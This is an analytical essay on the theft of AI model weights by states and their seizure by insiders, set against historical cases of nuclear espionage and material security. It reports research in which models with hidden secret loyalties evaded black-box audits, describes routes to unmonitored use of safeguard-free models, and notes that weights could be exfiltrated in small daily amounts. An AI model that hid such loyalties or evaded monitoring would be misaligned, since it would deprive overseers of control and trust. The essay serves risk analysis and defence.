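DeepSeek's open-weight R1 provides a rough natural experiment. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was one of the models given extra safeguards as a precaution. By July, according to the Centre for Future Generations, an updated version of R1 that anyone could download was outscoring Opus 4 on general tests. More than a year later, there is no known catastrophe from R1. But general scores are weak evidence of skill with weapons, and Anthropic now says Opus 4 was well below the level at which it could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, so a good outcome was to be expected.

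The record is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, so an open model that good has been available for barely four months. If such models caused a catastrophe once every two years on average, the chance of seeing none in the first four months would still be about 85%. Claude Mythos Preview, which probably crossed Anthropic's lower biological threshold, dates from April. If open-weight models lag four to eight months behind it, they would match it between August and December 2026. A biological attack could also take many months to prepare, so a plot that began with one of these models might not be visible yet.

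### The case for publishing weights, and Anthropic's position

Unlike theft, publishing a model's weights has public benefits to set against the danger. Users can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending anything to its developer, adapt it to their work and rely on it not to change. In June 2026, after the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic temporarily shut off both for everyone, while people with their own copies of open models were unaffected. Open models are also often cheaper. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

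Supporters of open release also argue that it helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a July 2026 breach for which OpenAI was responsible, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Hugging Face's experience shows that open models can help technically skilled defenders, but most hospitals lack that skill.

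Many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights that July, after reports that US officials might ban American businesses from using Chinese models. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its sales. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated one, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. It argued that a ban on business use would not prevent misuse, because legitimate American companies are not the likely misusers. It instead favored restricting China's access to chips, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

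Anthropic disputes the letter's claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. It worries most about biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument, because Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic's own models too, and it is a sensible way to find out which open models are too dangerous to publish. Anthropic admits that the tests would work only if they were global, so China would have to agree to them. It thinks this may be possible, since a biological attack would threaten China too.

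## Arguments about states that steal models and insiders who seize them

Experiments and past misuse involve existing models, but the people most worried about states and insiders are thinking of future models that could do AI research or replace soldiers, so their case has to rest on argument. Argument can show that a route to catastrophe is coherent, but not how likely anyone is to take it. The people making these arguments mostly admit this. Amodei wrote that nothing in *The Adolescence of Technology* was meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood".

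### Why a theft might hand over the whole lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case about states in June 2024, in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. It comes down to five claims:

1. Within a few years, a model will be able to do the work of an AI researcher.
2. Huge numbers of copies working at once will improve AI so fast that their owner soon has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.
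3. A lead of even a few months in superintelligence could decide a war.
4. The model that starts this process is a file, and China could steal it.
5. A theft at the right moment would therefore wipe out any American lead, even if China had been far behind.

Timing is essential to this argument. Aschenbrenner concedes that stealing GPT-4 would have done little for China without the methods behind it.

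The theft of a model by China could end badly even if China didn't win the race or want to hurt anyone. Aschenbrenner thinks a country that is one or two years ahead would have time to slow down and make superintelligence safe. If theft cut that lead to one or two months, he thinks both sides would rush, and either could lose control of what it built.

The fourth claim has the best support. Aschenbrenner quotes an unnamed security expert who thought that if China made stealing the weights its top priority, it could probably succeed even after a crash security programme by the companies. Anthropic's admission about states, made two years later, is consistent with that. Interest in AI companies as targets is also growing. According to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, Google's threat researchers reported in September 2026 that hackers with various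 motives had targeted proprietary models and source code.

The first claim looks much more plausible than it did in 2024. Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and in six months OpenAI increased a hundredfold the share of its computing power that goes to writing internal AI code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. But research also requires choosing what to try and running experiments, which use a lot of chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for results, and what the second claim predicts will take longer or not happen at all. The third claim depends on the second, and nobody has tested either.

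Aschenbrenner also predicted that American companies' secret methods would put them so far ahead that open-weight models would fade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), one forum writer's grading of the essays, marks this as wrong because the best open models were only three to six months behind. On that view, locking down the American companies "buys time, not denial". A commenter objected that open models were still far enough behind for the arms race to matter. The two views are compatible, because three to six months is a short delay at the 2026 pace of progress but could be decisive if AI began to improve itself as fast as Aschenbrenner expects.

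Aschenbrenner also warned that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Outsiders can't check whether they did. Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones, but this doesn't prove there were leaks, because they also make real inventions and distill American models. The acting director of CISA, a US security agency, said these distillation campaigns "threaten to close the gap", according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). If distillation can close more of the gap, stealing a model would add less.

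### The theft in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that presents a similar argument as a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rivals.

By mid-2026 in the story, China is about six months behind and has 12% of the world's computing power for AI. Its spies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders could take the current model, Agent-1, but they wait for a better one and risk being locked out. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, a model that can triple the pace at which OpenBrain improves its methods. OpenBrain detects the transfer and tells the White House. The president orders cyberattacks on China's AI project, but they do little damage because China has cut its computers off from outside networks.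 Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

The story's most useful idea is the decision to wait. A spy service that expects only one chance to steal a model has a good reason to leave today's models alone. If China's leaders think this way, the lack of any known theft up to 2026 is weak evidence of what they will do when a model can automate research.

Retaliation for the theft could also cause a catastrophe. A war over Taiwan could kill far more people than anything China did with Agent-2, and it could start even if the stolen model proved disappointing.

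Some of the scenario's assumptions have held up well. OpenBrain reaches SL3 before the theft, and the December 2026 ratings put OpenAI and Anthropic at about that level. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts China's actual lag at about six and a half months.

The story's assumption that China has 12% of the world's AI computing power looks too high. That share would leave everyone else together with about seven times as much as China, but according to 80,000 Hours, the United States alone has roughly 16 times as much. In the story, China also starts merging its best researchers into a single project in mid-2026, whereas *Red Lines* (2026) counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models that June.

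*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Kokotajlo and Lifland's own organisation, the AI Futures Project, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening during 2027. The top American companies were also within about two months of each other, compared with three to nine months in the scenario. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had found the scenario far-fetched, wrote a year later that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

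This record is a reason to take the scenario's account of AI progress seriously, but it provides almost no evidence about the theft. Forecasters can extend trends in revenue and test scores, but they have no such trend for predicting whether Chinese leaders will decide to steal a particular model. By the scenario's own account, its forecasts are much less well grounded after 2026, and the theft comes in 2027. The scenario's detail can also mislead, because each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as told.

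### Chips, talent and a model that ages

A state that steals a model still has to compete with the country it stole from. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, told a House committee in July 2026 that chips give America a large structural advantage, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). He wanted tighter export controls and criticised the Trump administration for loosening them.

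Aschenbrenner anticipated this objection. He thought China might build power plants and data centres faster than the United States, in which case matching American models would be enough for it to win. China has a 16-fold disadvantage in computing power, so it isn't close to that yet. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from 2025, suggests that China could get around the shortage by distilling a stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer chips. That would help its army and companies use the model's abilities, but it would help less with research, because the experiments would still need chips.

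The objection that a state would lack the talent to use a stolen model is weak for China. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree there, and a growing number stay, according to 80,000 Hours. The objection is stronger for most other countries. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal American research secrets, but Russia can do little with them because it has no serious AI project.

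A stolen model also becomes outdated. Suppose China is six months behind, steals the newest American model and catches up. If the Americans' extra chips let them improve their models twice as fast as China can, they will make a year's worth of Chinese progress in the next six months, and China will be six months behind again. The factor of two is invented, but the scenario follows a similar pattern, with OpenBrain already building a better model, Agent-3, a month after the theft.

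Aschenbrenner is therefore right that a theft could give away the whole lead, but the thief would probably fall behind again unless it had the chips to keep up. The theft would have lasting effects if the thief could steal each new model, or if it used the months before it fell behind to do something irreversible, such as fighting a war or building a repressive system that its population could not undo.

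### Treating weights like weapons material

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also believe that superintelligence could determine who dominates the world, but think racing for it would be a mistake. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they published *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025.

Their plan for dealing with rival powers is deterrence. A state that saw a competitor about to dominate through AI would sabotage the project, with cyberattacks if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. Since every major power would expect this, none should try to dominate this way. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

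Terrorists are harder to deter, so the plan for them is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous technology from spreading. Governments would track AI chips and guard the weights of dangerous models much as they guard the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The two parts are in tension. To sabotage a project, a state has to know what its rival is building and be able to reach it. Security strong enough to keep foreign spies away from the weights would also hide much of that information from them. A government that could no longer see into a rival's project might assume the worst and attack early. It might also find that sabotage no longer worked, as the American president does in *AI 2027*.

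It would also be hard to say when a rival had gone too far, and a threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. Companies release a slightly better model every few weeks or months, and no single release is obviously a bid for domination.

The case for nonproliferation needs fewer assumptions. It requires only that some models could help a terrorist group, not that superintelligence is near. But a thief can copy weights without removing the originals, and guarding them only delays a terrorist group because open-weight models keep catching up.

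### Resilience as the alternative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think nonproliferation is a brittle approach. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new tools. They say nonproliferation works only if everyone who can build a dangerous model cooperates, and falling costs keep adding to their number. A society that has relied on keeping the technology secret is then poorly prepared when it spreads.

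Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to nonproliferation. Resilience means strengthening the things an attacker would target. People can fix software, protect power grids and improve public health systems without knowing which model an attacker will use. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nonproliferation concentrates AI in a few companies, so a failure at one of them does more damage.

The spread of open-weight models in 2026 supports their doubts about keeping capabilities secret. Progress in AI hacking fits their view less well, because attackers can use a tool before institutions adopt it. Resilience also does little against a state that wants a military advantage or control over its own people.

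The best policy is probably both to guard the weights and to prepare for attacks. If guarding the weights delays an attack by six months, the delay helps only if somebody uses it to fix software or stock vaccines. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case against relying on secrecy, but not against securing the weights. Their warning about concentration is harder to answer, because a company that keeps outsiders away from its best model may make it easier for an insider to misuse it.

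### Why an insider may not need to steal anything

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. They think the people most likely to do this are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

An executive who wanted to seize a model would not have to copy its weights, because he or she already has the model, the chips and the staff who run it. Companies also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards of the public product, so that researchers can test what a model can do. An executive could ask for unmonitored use of such a version by arguing that monitoring slows the work, and most employees would find it hard to refuse.

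*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar path, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually use it to gather power. It adds that outsiders who had stolen the model could do the same. They would be at a disadvantage, though, because they would need chips and a foothold in the country they wanted to rule.

An insider therefore skips the hardest part of a theft, but still has to want power and succeed in taking it. Davidson and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how many people would try. They suggest many would be opportunists, who would never plan a coup but might go along with one if an AI adviser showed them it would be easy. Others might convince themselves that taking control was the only way to prevent a disaster. Both explanations seem believable, but we can't use them to estimate how likely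 an attempt is.

An insider's advantage would be greatest if nobody else had a comparable model. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, software improvements alone would produce three years of progress in four months. GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, came three years before ChatGPT. If that happened, a company with a four-month lead would have models that no rival or government could match, and that perhaps none of them could properly inspect.

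The top American companies are too close together for any to have a lead like that in late 2026. Some power is already concentrated, though, since a small group at Anthropic decided which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said in an interview that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrated in a few AI companies.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

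A coup has always needed a lot of people, and even dictators have to keep enough people on their side. Soldiers have to turn up, officials have to carry out orders, and other workers have to keep the country running. Any of them can refuse, go on strike or warn somebody. In 1973, for example, the US attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him.

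A leader attempting a coup normally has to persuade, pay or frighten thousands of soldiers. This check disappears if AI replaces the soldiers and obeys one leader, which Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty. The leader might not even need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. After the coup, the new ruler could replace even the original supporters, who in most dictatorships are best placed to remove a ruler. Amodei makes the same argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential* about a fully automated drone army, which might carry out unlawful orders that trained professionals would question.

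Machines could be safer than human soldiers, who have taken part in many coups. A robot that reliably refused illegal orders would be a stronger safeguard than an army officer with political ambitions. The risk depends on who decides what the machines obey. In one of Davidson's examples, a government hurriedly buys military robots during a crisis. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority.

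No major army has replaced its soldiers with AI, so this part of the argument is about the future. Davidson and colleagues say all three of their risk factors require AI far more advanced than the systems of April 2025. An elected leader who wanted to dismantle a democracy more slowly might manage with less advanced AI. Loyal AI in government offices could watch opponents and spread propaganda without leaking embarrassing instructions to the press.

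### Loyalties that nobody can see

A model could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve everyone while working for one person. In Davidson's account, an executive has AI systems build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models pass it on to their successors, until secretly loyal systems run parts of the government or the army.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested an early part of this idea. Researchers trained models of three sizes to have a secret loyalty, then audited them by asking questions and reading the answers. The audits mostly missed the loyalty. Detection improved when the auditors knew whom the model was meant to favour, but was still poor. Checking the training data reliably revealed the examples that had created the loyalty. Davidson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which auditors who could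 see the training data found a model's hidden objective and a team without that access did not.

These loyalties were narrow, while a coup would need a model that could pursue someone's interests flexibly for years without being detected. The experiments also didn't test whether an executive could hide the work from colleagues. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought hiding it would be very difficult in a prominent model, because it would take a lot of technical work that other people would notice. That protection weakens as AI takes over the work. If a few executives are directing thousands of AI researchers, there may be no human engineer left to notice anything strange in the training data.

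### Fewer thieves, but also fewer witnesses

The usual advice for preventing theft is to give fewer people access to secrets. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of a given breakthrough, and would vet them, isolate their work and watch them closely. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, predicts that about 2,000 people will have access to the leading American company's most valuable research secrets in 2026. It predicts that this number will fall to 200 in 2027 and then to about 100, as AI takes over research and spying becomes a bigger worry.

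The same cuts in access raise the risk of a coup, because they leave fewer people who might notice a takeover and report it. Davidson and colleagues note that a leader could use security as an excuse to restrict the best model to a very small group. They even list theft as something that might increase the number of organisations with frontier models, which would make it harder for any one of them to dominate.

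A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Dean assumes that 0.5% of these employees are passing secrets to a foreign power, roughly the rate among the Manhattan Project's most important staff. Suppose also that each person with access has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of noticing a takeover and reporting it in time.

| People with access | Chance that at least one is a spy | Chance that at least one reports a takeover |
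|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 200 | 63% | 98% |
| 100 | 39% | 87% |
| 10 | 5% | 18% |

With these numbers, going from 2,000 people to 100 makes a spy much less likely and reduces oversight only slightly. Going from 100 to 10 nearly eliminates the chance of a spy but also removes most of the potential whistleblowers. The calculation is too optimistic about small groups because it treats people as independent, while a leader planning to seize a model will choose the ten most loyal people rather than ten at random.

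The table also exaggerates the danger of theft, because a spy on the staff can't necessarily steal the weights. A company can require several people to approve any copying, so one spy is not enough.

### How to keep a secret and still be watched

The conflict is less severe than it looks, because a thief has to copy the weights, while an insider planning a takeover has to use the model for a long time without anyone objecting. A company could therefore let almost nobody copy the weights but let many people use the model through a monitored service, with some of them able to see how everyone else, including the chief executive, was using it.

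Davidson and colleagues propose similar safeguards. Access to unrestricted versions of a model would require several people's approval, and the company would record every use. Different teams would handle different stages of training, so that no single team could plant a hidden loyalty. The company would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model to show whether anyone had altered it. Employees and outside auditors would have access to the models that do AI research. Models with strong hacking skills would go first to the people who defend critical systems. Several government bodies would oversee any military abilities, and politicians from all major parties would learn what the models could do.

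A powerful executive might simply remove these controls. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but expect that controls written into government contracts would be harder to drop, and that even weak ones would discourage opportunists. That seems reasonable for someone who gradually becomes tempted, but much less so for someone who has already decided on a coup. Even if a company locks away its official unrestricted version, some of its staff could still make another, because researchers routinely retrain models.

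Independent boards are another possible check on company leaders. Amodei points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, and says the industry should look for stronger arrangements. OpenAI's experience is discouraging, because its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The employees decided the outcome, and they would have much less leverage if AI did their work.

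Auditing models for hidden loyalties can make theft easier. Auditors need the training data and possibly the code, which are among the secrets that foreign intelligence services most want, and each outside auditor is another person to bribe and another computer to break into. Davidson and colleagues suggest that auditors could question an AI system that has seen the secret material but can't reveal it. That would protect the secrets, but if the company's own models already had a hidden loyalty, the system answering the auditors might have it too.

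Governments could do some of the monitoring, and Aschenbrenner thinks only a government has the powers and experience to stop a determined foreign spy service. He expects the United States to eventually run AI development as a national security project. This would probably be the best arrangement for preventing theft but the worst for preventing a takeover, because it would put the strongest models, the army and the power to classify information under the same head of state. Davidson and colleagues would avoid a single national project unless other dangers made it necessary. If there has to be one, they want courts, legislators and ideally allied governments to oversee it, and several companies to sell access to its models. The overseers would need to know enough to recognise an abuse, and foreign spies would try to recruit them.

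## Stolen atomic secrets and nuclear material

The proposal to guard weights like weapons material raises the question of how well countries have guarded their nuclear secrets and materials. Spies and employees have stolen nuclear designs several times, which helped the Soviet Union and Pakistan build bombs. Thieves have also taken uranium and plutonium, but there is no confirmed case of a terrorist group getting enough for a bomb, or of anyone stealing a finished weapon. Weights have something in common with both the designs and the weapons, so the comparison can be alarming or reassuring depending on which people have in mind.

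### What Fuchs and Hall passed on

Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist and communist who joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, as part of a British team. Britain vouched for him, and the Americans accepted this "without further inquiry", according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In 1944 he worked in New York on a method of enriching uranium, which means concentrating the rare form that a bomb needs. He then moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons.

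Fuchs told Soviet intelligence how to use ordinary explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts, a method called implosion. He also supplied a sketch of the American bomb with its important dimensions, according to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article about the historian David Holloway's book on the Soviet programme. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, separately gave away information about the same bomb.

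At least two other people spied at Los Alamos, but they did much less damage than Fuchs. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) compares what each could have known. Seborer was a technician who worked on the circuit that set off the explosives, and David Greenglass was a machinist. The laboratory told people like them only what they needed for their own tasks. Fuchs belonged to the scientific staff, so he could attend meetings across the whole laboratory. This is good evidence for dividing up secrets, as some experts want AI companies to do, but the division has to apply to senior researchers too.

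Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that security officers at Los Alamos listened to phone calls and read mail but didn't catch a single spy there. Britain arrested Fuchs in early 1950, months after the first Soviet test. Nobody ever charged Hall, and historians identified Seborer only in 2019. In 1945, officials knew of no spies at Los Alamos, although there were at least four. Frontier model weights could likewise have been stolen even though no theft is known.

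### How much time the secrets saved

The Joint Committee estimated that spying had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. It didn't know about Hall, and it counted Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had fled to the Soviet Union, as a spy, though nobody had proved he was one. Carnegie Quarterly reports that without the intelligence, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, instead of testing one in August 1949. Together these estimates suggest that spying saved about one and a half to three years. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure the time saved well, because Soviet scientists repeated all the work themselves.

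They repeated it partly because a stolen design could be a trap. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, and nobody acted on it. The country was fighting for its survival, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the spies' information was too good to be true. A thief with a stolen AI model would have less reason for suspicion, because running the model shows within minutes whether it works. (Hidden sabotage would be harder to rule out.)

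Even with the American design, the Soviet Union took four years from Hiroshima to its first test. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin writes that the United States had needed only three and a half years to invent the bomb, and that no country since has built one faster. The Soviet Union's main obstacles were industry and uranium. In August 1945 it didn't know where its uranium would come from, because an American-led trust had secretly bought up 97% of the world's known supply.

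In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says Soviet scientists found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which they estimated saved them a year in building their first experimental reactor. The Joint Committee credited the spies with saving not much more time than that. By 1951 the Soviet project involved over 600,000 people, at least half of them looking for uranium or mining it. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the American one, but the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium, and problems with its first production reactor shut it down for a year.

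The stolen secrets helped the Soviet Union less with the hydrogen bomb than with the atomic bomb. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American idea for a hydrogen bomb, which later turned out not to work. The Soviet Union set up two groups to study the weapon and showed the intelligence to only one of them. The first design it tested, in 1953, came from Andrei Sakharov, who was in the other group.

American forecasters badly overestimated how long the US nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told Congress it might last 20 years. In 1948 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Gordin notes that none of the forecasts explicitly allowed for espionage. Forecasters could overestimate an AI company's lead in the same way if they assume that its rivals have to work everything out for themselves.

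Getting the bomb two years early may have mattered a great deal. North Korea invaded the South ten months after the Soviet test, with Stalin's approval, and some historians think he would have been more cautious without the bomb. Others think the communist victory in China influenced him more. But the theft did not lead to a nuclear war, and Sakharov believed the world was safer with two nuclear powers than with one.

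### Khan and the centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan's theft of centrifuge designs from the Netherlands took much longer to have its full effect. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch company in 1972 that helped develop gas centrifuges for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, so that the heavier atoms move outwards. The United States had pressed the Dutch to classify the technology in the 1960s, partly because it feared a foreigner would see the designs, according to Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021). Khan still saw the designs, and he took copies home to Pakistan at the end of 1975.

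A Dutch court convicted A. Q. Khan in his absence in 1983, but a higher court overturned the verdict. Pakistan's nuclear programme continued. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush refused to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, which stopped American aid. Pakistan tested its first bomb in May 1998.

By then Khan had been selling the technology for years. He offered centrifuge designs to Iran in 1987, according to Treverton and Arms in *The father of Iran’s nuclear programme*, and he used shell companies and middlemen in more than 20 countries. North Korea and Libya also became customers. In October 2003, 28 years after the theft and 16 years after the offer to Iran, Western governments stopped the *BBC China*, a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya (RUSI, *AQ Khan Redux?*). A Swiss family also gave Libya technical data and training, and the authorities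 barely noticed until Libya abandoned its programme, according to *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related*. The full extent of Khan's dealings was still unknown when Laufer summarised the evidence in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005).

Khan's career is the clearest precedent for stolen secrets spreading further after the theft. The designs first helped one government, then reached countries that probably couldn't have stolen them themselves. American intelligence had penetrated at least part of the network by 2000, but the response was slow, partly because Pakistan was too useful an ally to punish for much of this period.

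The delay would have been more dangerous if centrifuges had been easy to build. Their rotors turn at more than 100,000 revolutions a minute, at the limits of modern engineering, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*. Libya never got a working enrichment plant, and Iran did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006. The buyer of a stolen model could download it in an afternoon, leaving authorities no factory in Malaysia to notice or ship to stop. But Khan's designs from the 1970s were still worth buying in 2003, while even a two-year-old model would offer little that people couldn't download for free.

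### How much nuclear material goes missing

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material went missing or turned up where it shouldn't be. By the end of 2025, it listed 4,626 incidents since 1993. They included 730 thefts or attempted thefts, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA report* (2026), and more than half of the thefts took place during transport.

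These incidents are less alarming than their number suggests. Feder (2026), in *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material*, reports that only about 14% of them involved nuclear material of any kind. Most of the rest involved industrial and medical sources, contaminated scrap metal, or similar items, which can make people ill but can't produce a nuclear explosion. The nuclear material category also includes ordinary uranium, which is useless for a bomb without enrichment.

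An older count, of incidents involving trafficking or malicious intent, is a closer measure of the danger. By 2019, there had been 290 of these. Twelve involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*. Most known seizures of weapon-usable material have been of gram quantities. The IAEA's rule of thumb for the amount that could make a bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

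The database covers only what governments choose to report, so it omits thefts that nobody noticed. Of the 145 countries that take part, 34 reported incidents in 2025, according to Environment Africa Magazine (2026). The annual total rose from 147 to 236, but the IAEA attributed the increase to late reports of older incidents.

Nuclear material is easier to keep track of than copies of a file, because theft reduces the amount left, but the counts have never been exact. In the preface to *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais 2013), Sokolski mentions hundreds of bombs' worth of material unaccounted for at American weapons plants from the Cold War. Much of that probably reflects measurement errors and residue in pipes. Sokolski also mentions at least 100 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium that a Pennsylvania plant lost in the 1960s and that Israeli agents may have stolen.

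A thief can hide small thefts of nuclear material within the losses that a facility expects. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian laboratory, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium this way, taking a little at a time. Police found the uranium by chance when they arrested him with acquaintances who had stolen something else. Someone copying an AI model's weights could try the same thing by sending out so little data each day that it looks like normal traffic.

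### Paying to secure the Soviet stockpile

The collapse of the Soviet Union left tens of thousands of warheads, and enough material for many more, in the care of guards and scientists who sometimes went unpaid. In late 1991 Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million helping its former enemy secure and dismantle the weapons. The effort, often called Nunn-Lugar after the two senators behind it, grew into several programmes that cost more than $10 billion over two decades. Only part of the money went on guarding material, and much of the rest paid for destroying missiles, submarines and chemical weapons.

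American teams helped install fences, cameras and detectors at Russian sites and move nuclear material into fewer buildings. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all the warheads on their territory to Russia. In 1994 the United States bought and flew out about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a poorly protected factory in Kazakhstan. That was enough for 24 bombs by the IAEA's rule of thumb. Under a separate commercial deal worth about $17 billion, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for roughly 20,000 bombs, into fuel for American power stations. Russia ended most of the security cooperation in 2014.

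It is impossible to know how many thefts this effort prevented, but it seems worth the money, since a single bomb in a city could have cost far more. Diluting the uranium was the most reliable part, because nobody can steal bomb material that no longer exists. Developers can get some of this benefit by keeping fewer copies of their weights and deleting unused models. But paying the owner cannot secure a copy that a thief already has.

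### Bombs in the middle of a coup

Plotters in two coups also came close to nuclear weapons. In April 1961 four French generals seized power in Algiers to stop Algeria from becoming independent, while scientists at Reggan, in the Sahara, were preparing a nuclear test. One of the generals, Maurice Challe, telephoned the commander at the site, Jean Thiry, and asked him to keep the "little bomb" for them. The French government ordered Thiry to go ahead with the test. He hesitated, and some of the troops around him openly sympathised with the rebels. An engineer drove the nuclear part of the device to the test tower in his own Citroën while the guarded official convoy travelled empty. Thiry set the device off at dawn on 25 April, a few hours after the coup collapsed.

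In his chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais, Tertrais concludes that the device was never really at risk, although people have often told this story as a narrow escape. The rebels made no serious attempt to capture it, and they could hardly have used it, because it was a test device that an automated mechanism in the tower had to assemble, not a weapon that soldiers could carry off. President de Gaulle brought the test forward mainly to show who was in charge. The rebels could still have used the device for blackmail, and for a day or two its fate depended partly on one general's loyalty.

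Some of the officers behind the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016 were at Incirlik, an air base where the United States keeps about 50 nuclear bombs, by outside estimates. A Turkish tanker aircraft from the base refuelled the jets that bombed parliament, according to *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016). The base's Turkish commander asked the Americans for asylum, but they refused. Turkish authorities arrested him and also cut off mains electricity to the base, leaving American forces on generators for about six days.

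There is no public evidence that the plotters tried to take the bombs. The bombs were in underground vaults, and the base had no aircraft equipped to deliver them, according to Business Insider's *50 H-bombs are 'waiting to be used or misused'*. But the American guards were relying on a host country whose own forces were fighting each other. AI companies that build data centres abroad would face a similar problem in a crisis. Their position would be worse in one respect, because a captured data centre already contains everything needed to run a model.

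### Coded locks for warheads and weights

The bombs at Incirlik also reportedly had coded locks, which the US military calls permissive action links. The US introduced these locks because a congressional committee discovered in 1960 that only one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine protected some American nuclear weapons in Europe. The military was slow to modernise them. Sokolski and Tertrais report that in the early 1980s about half the American weapons in Europe still had old four-digit combination locks.

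A modern lock sits deep inside the warhead and blocks the arming signals until someone enters the right code. Too many wrong guesses disable the weapon. A captor with enough time and skill might get around the lock, or take out the uranium or plutonium and build a cruder bomb, but the lock prevents immediate use and gives the owner time to recover the weapon.

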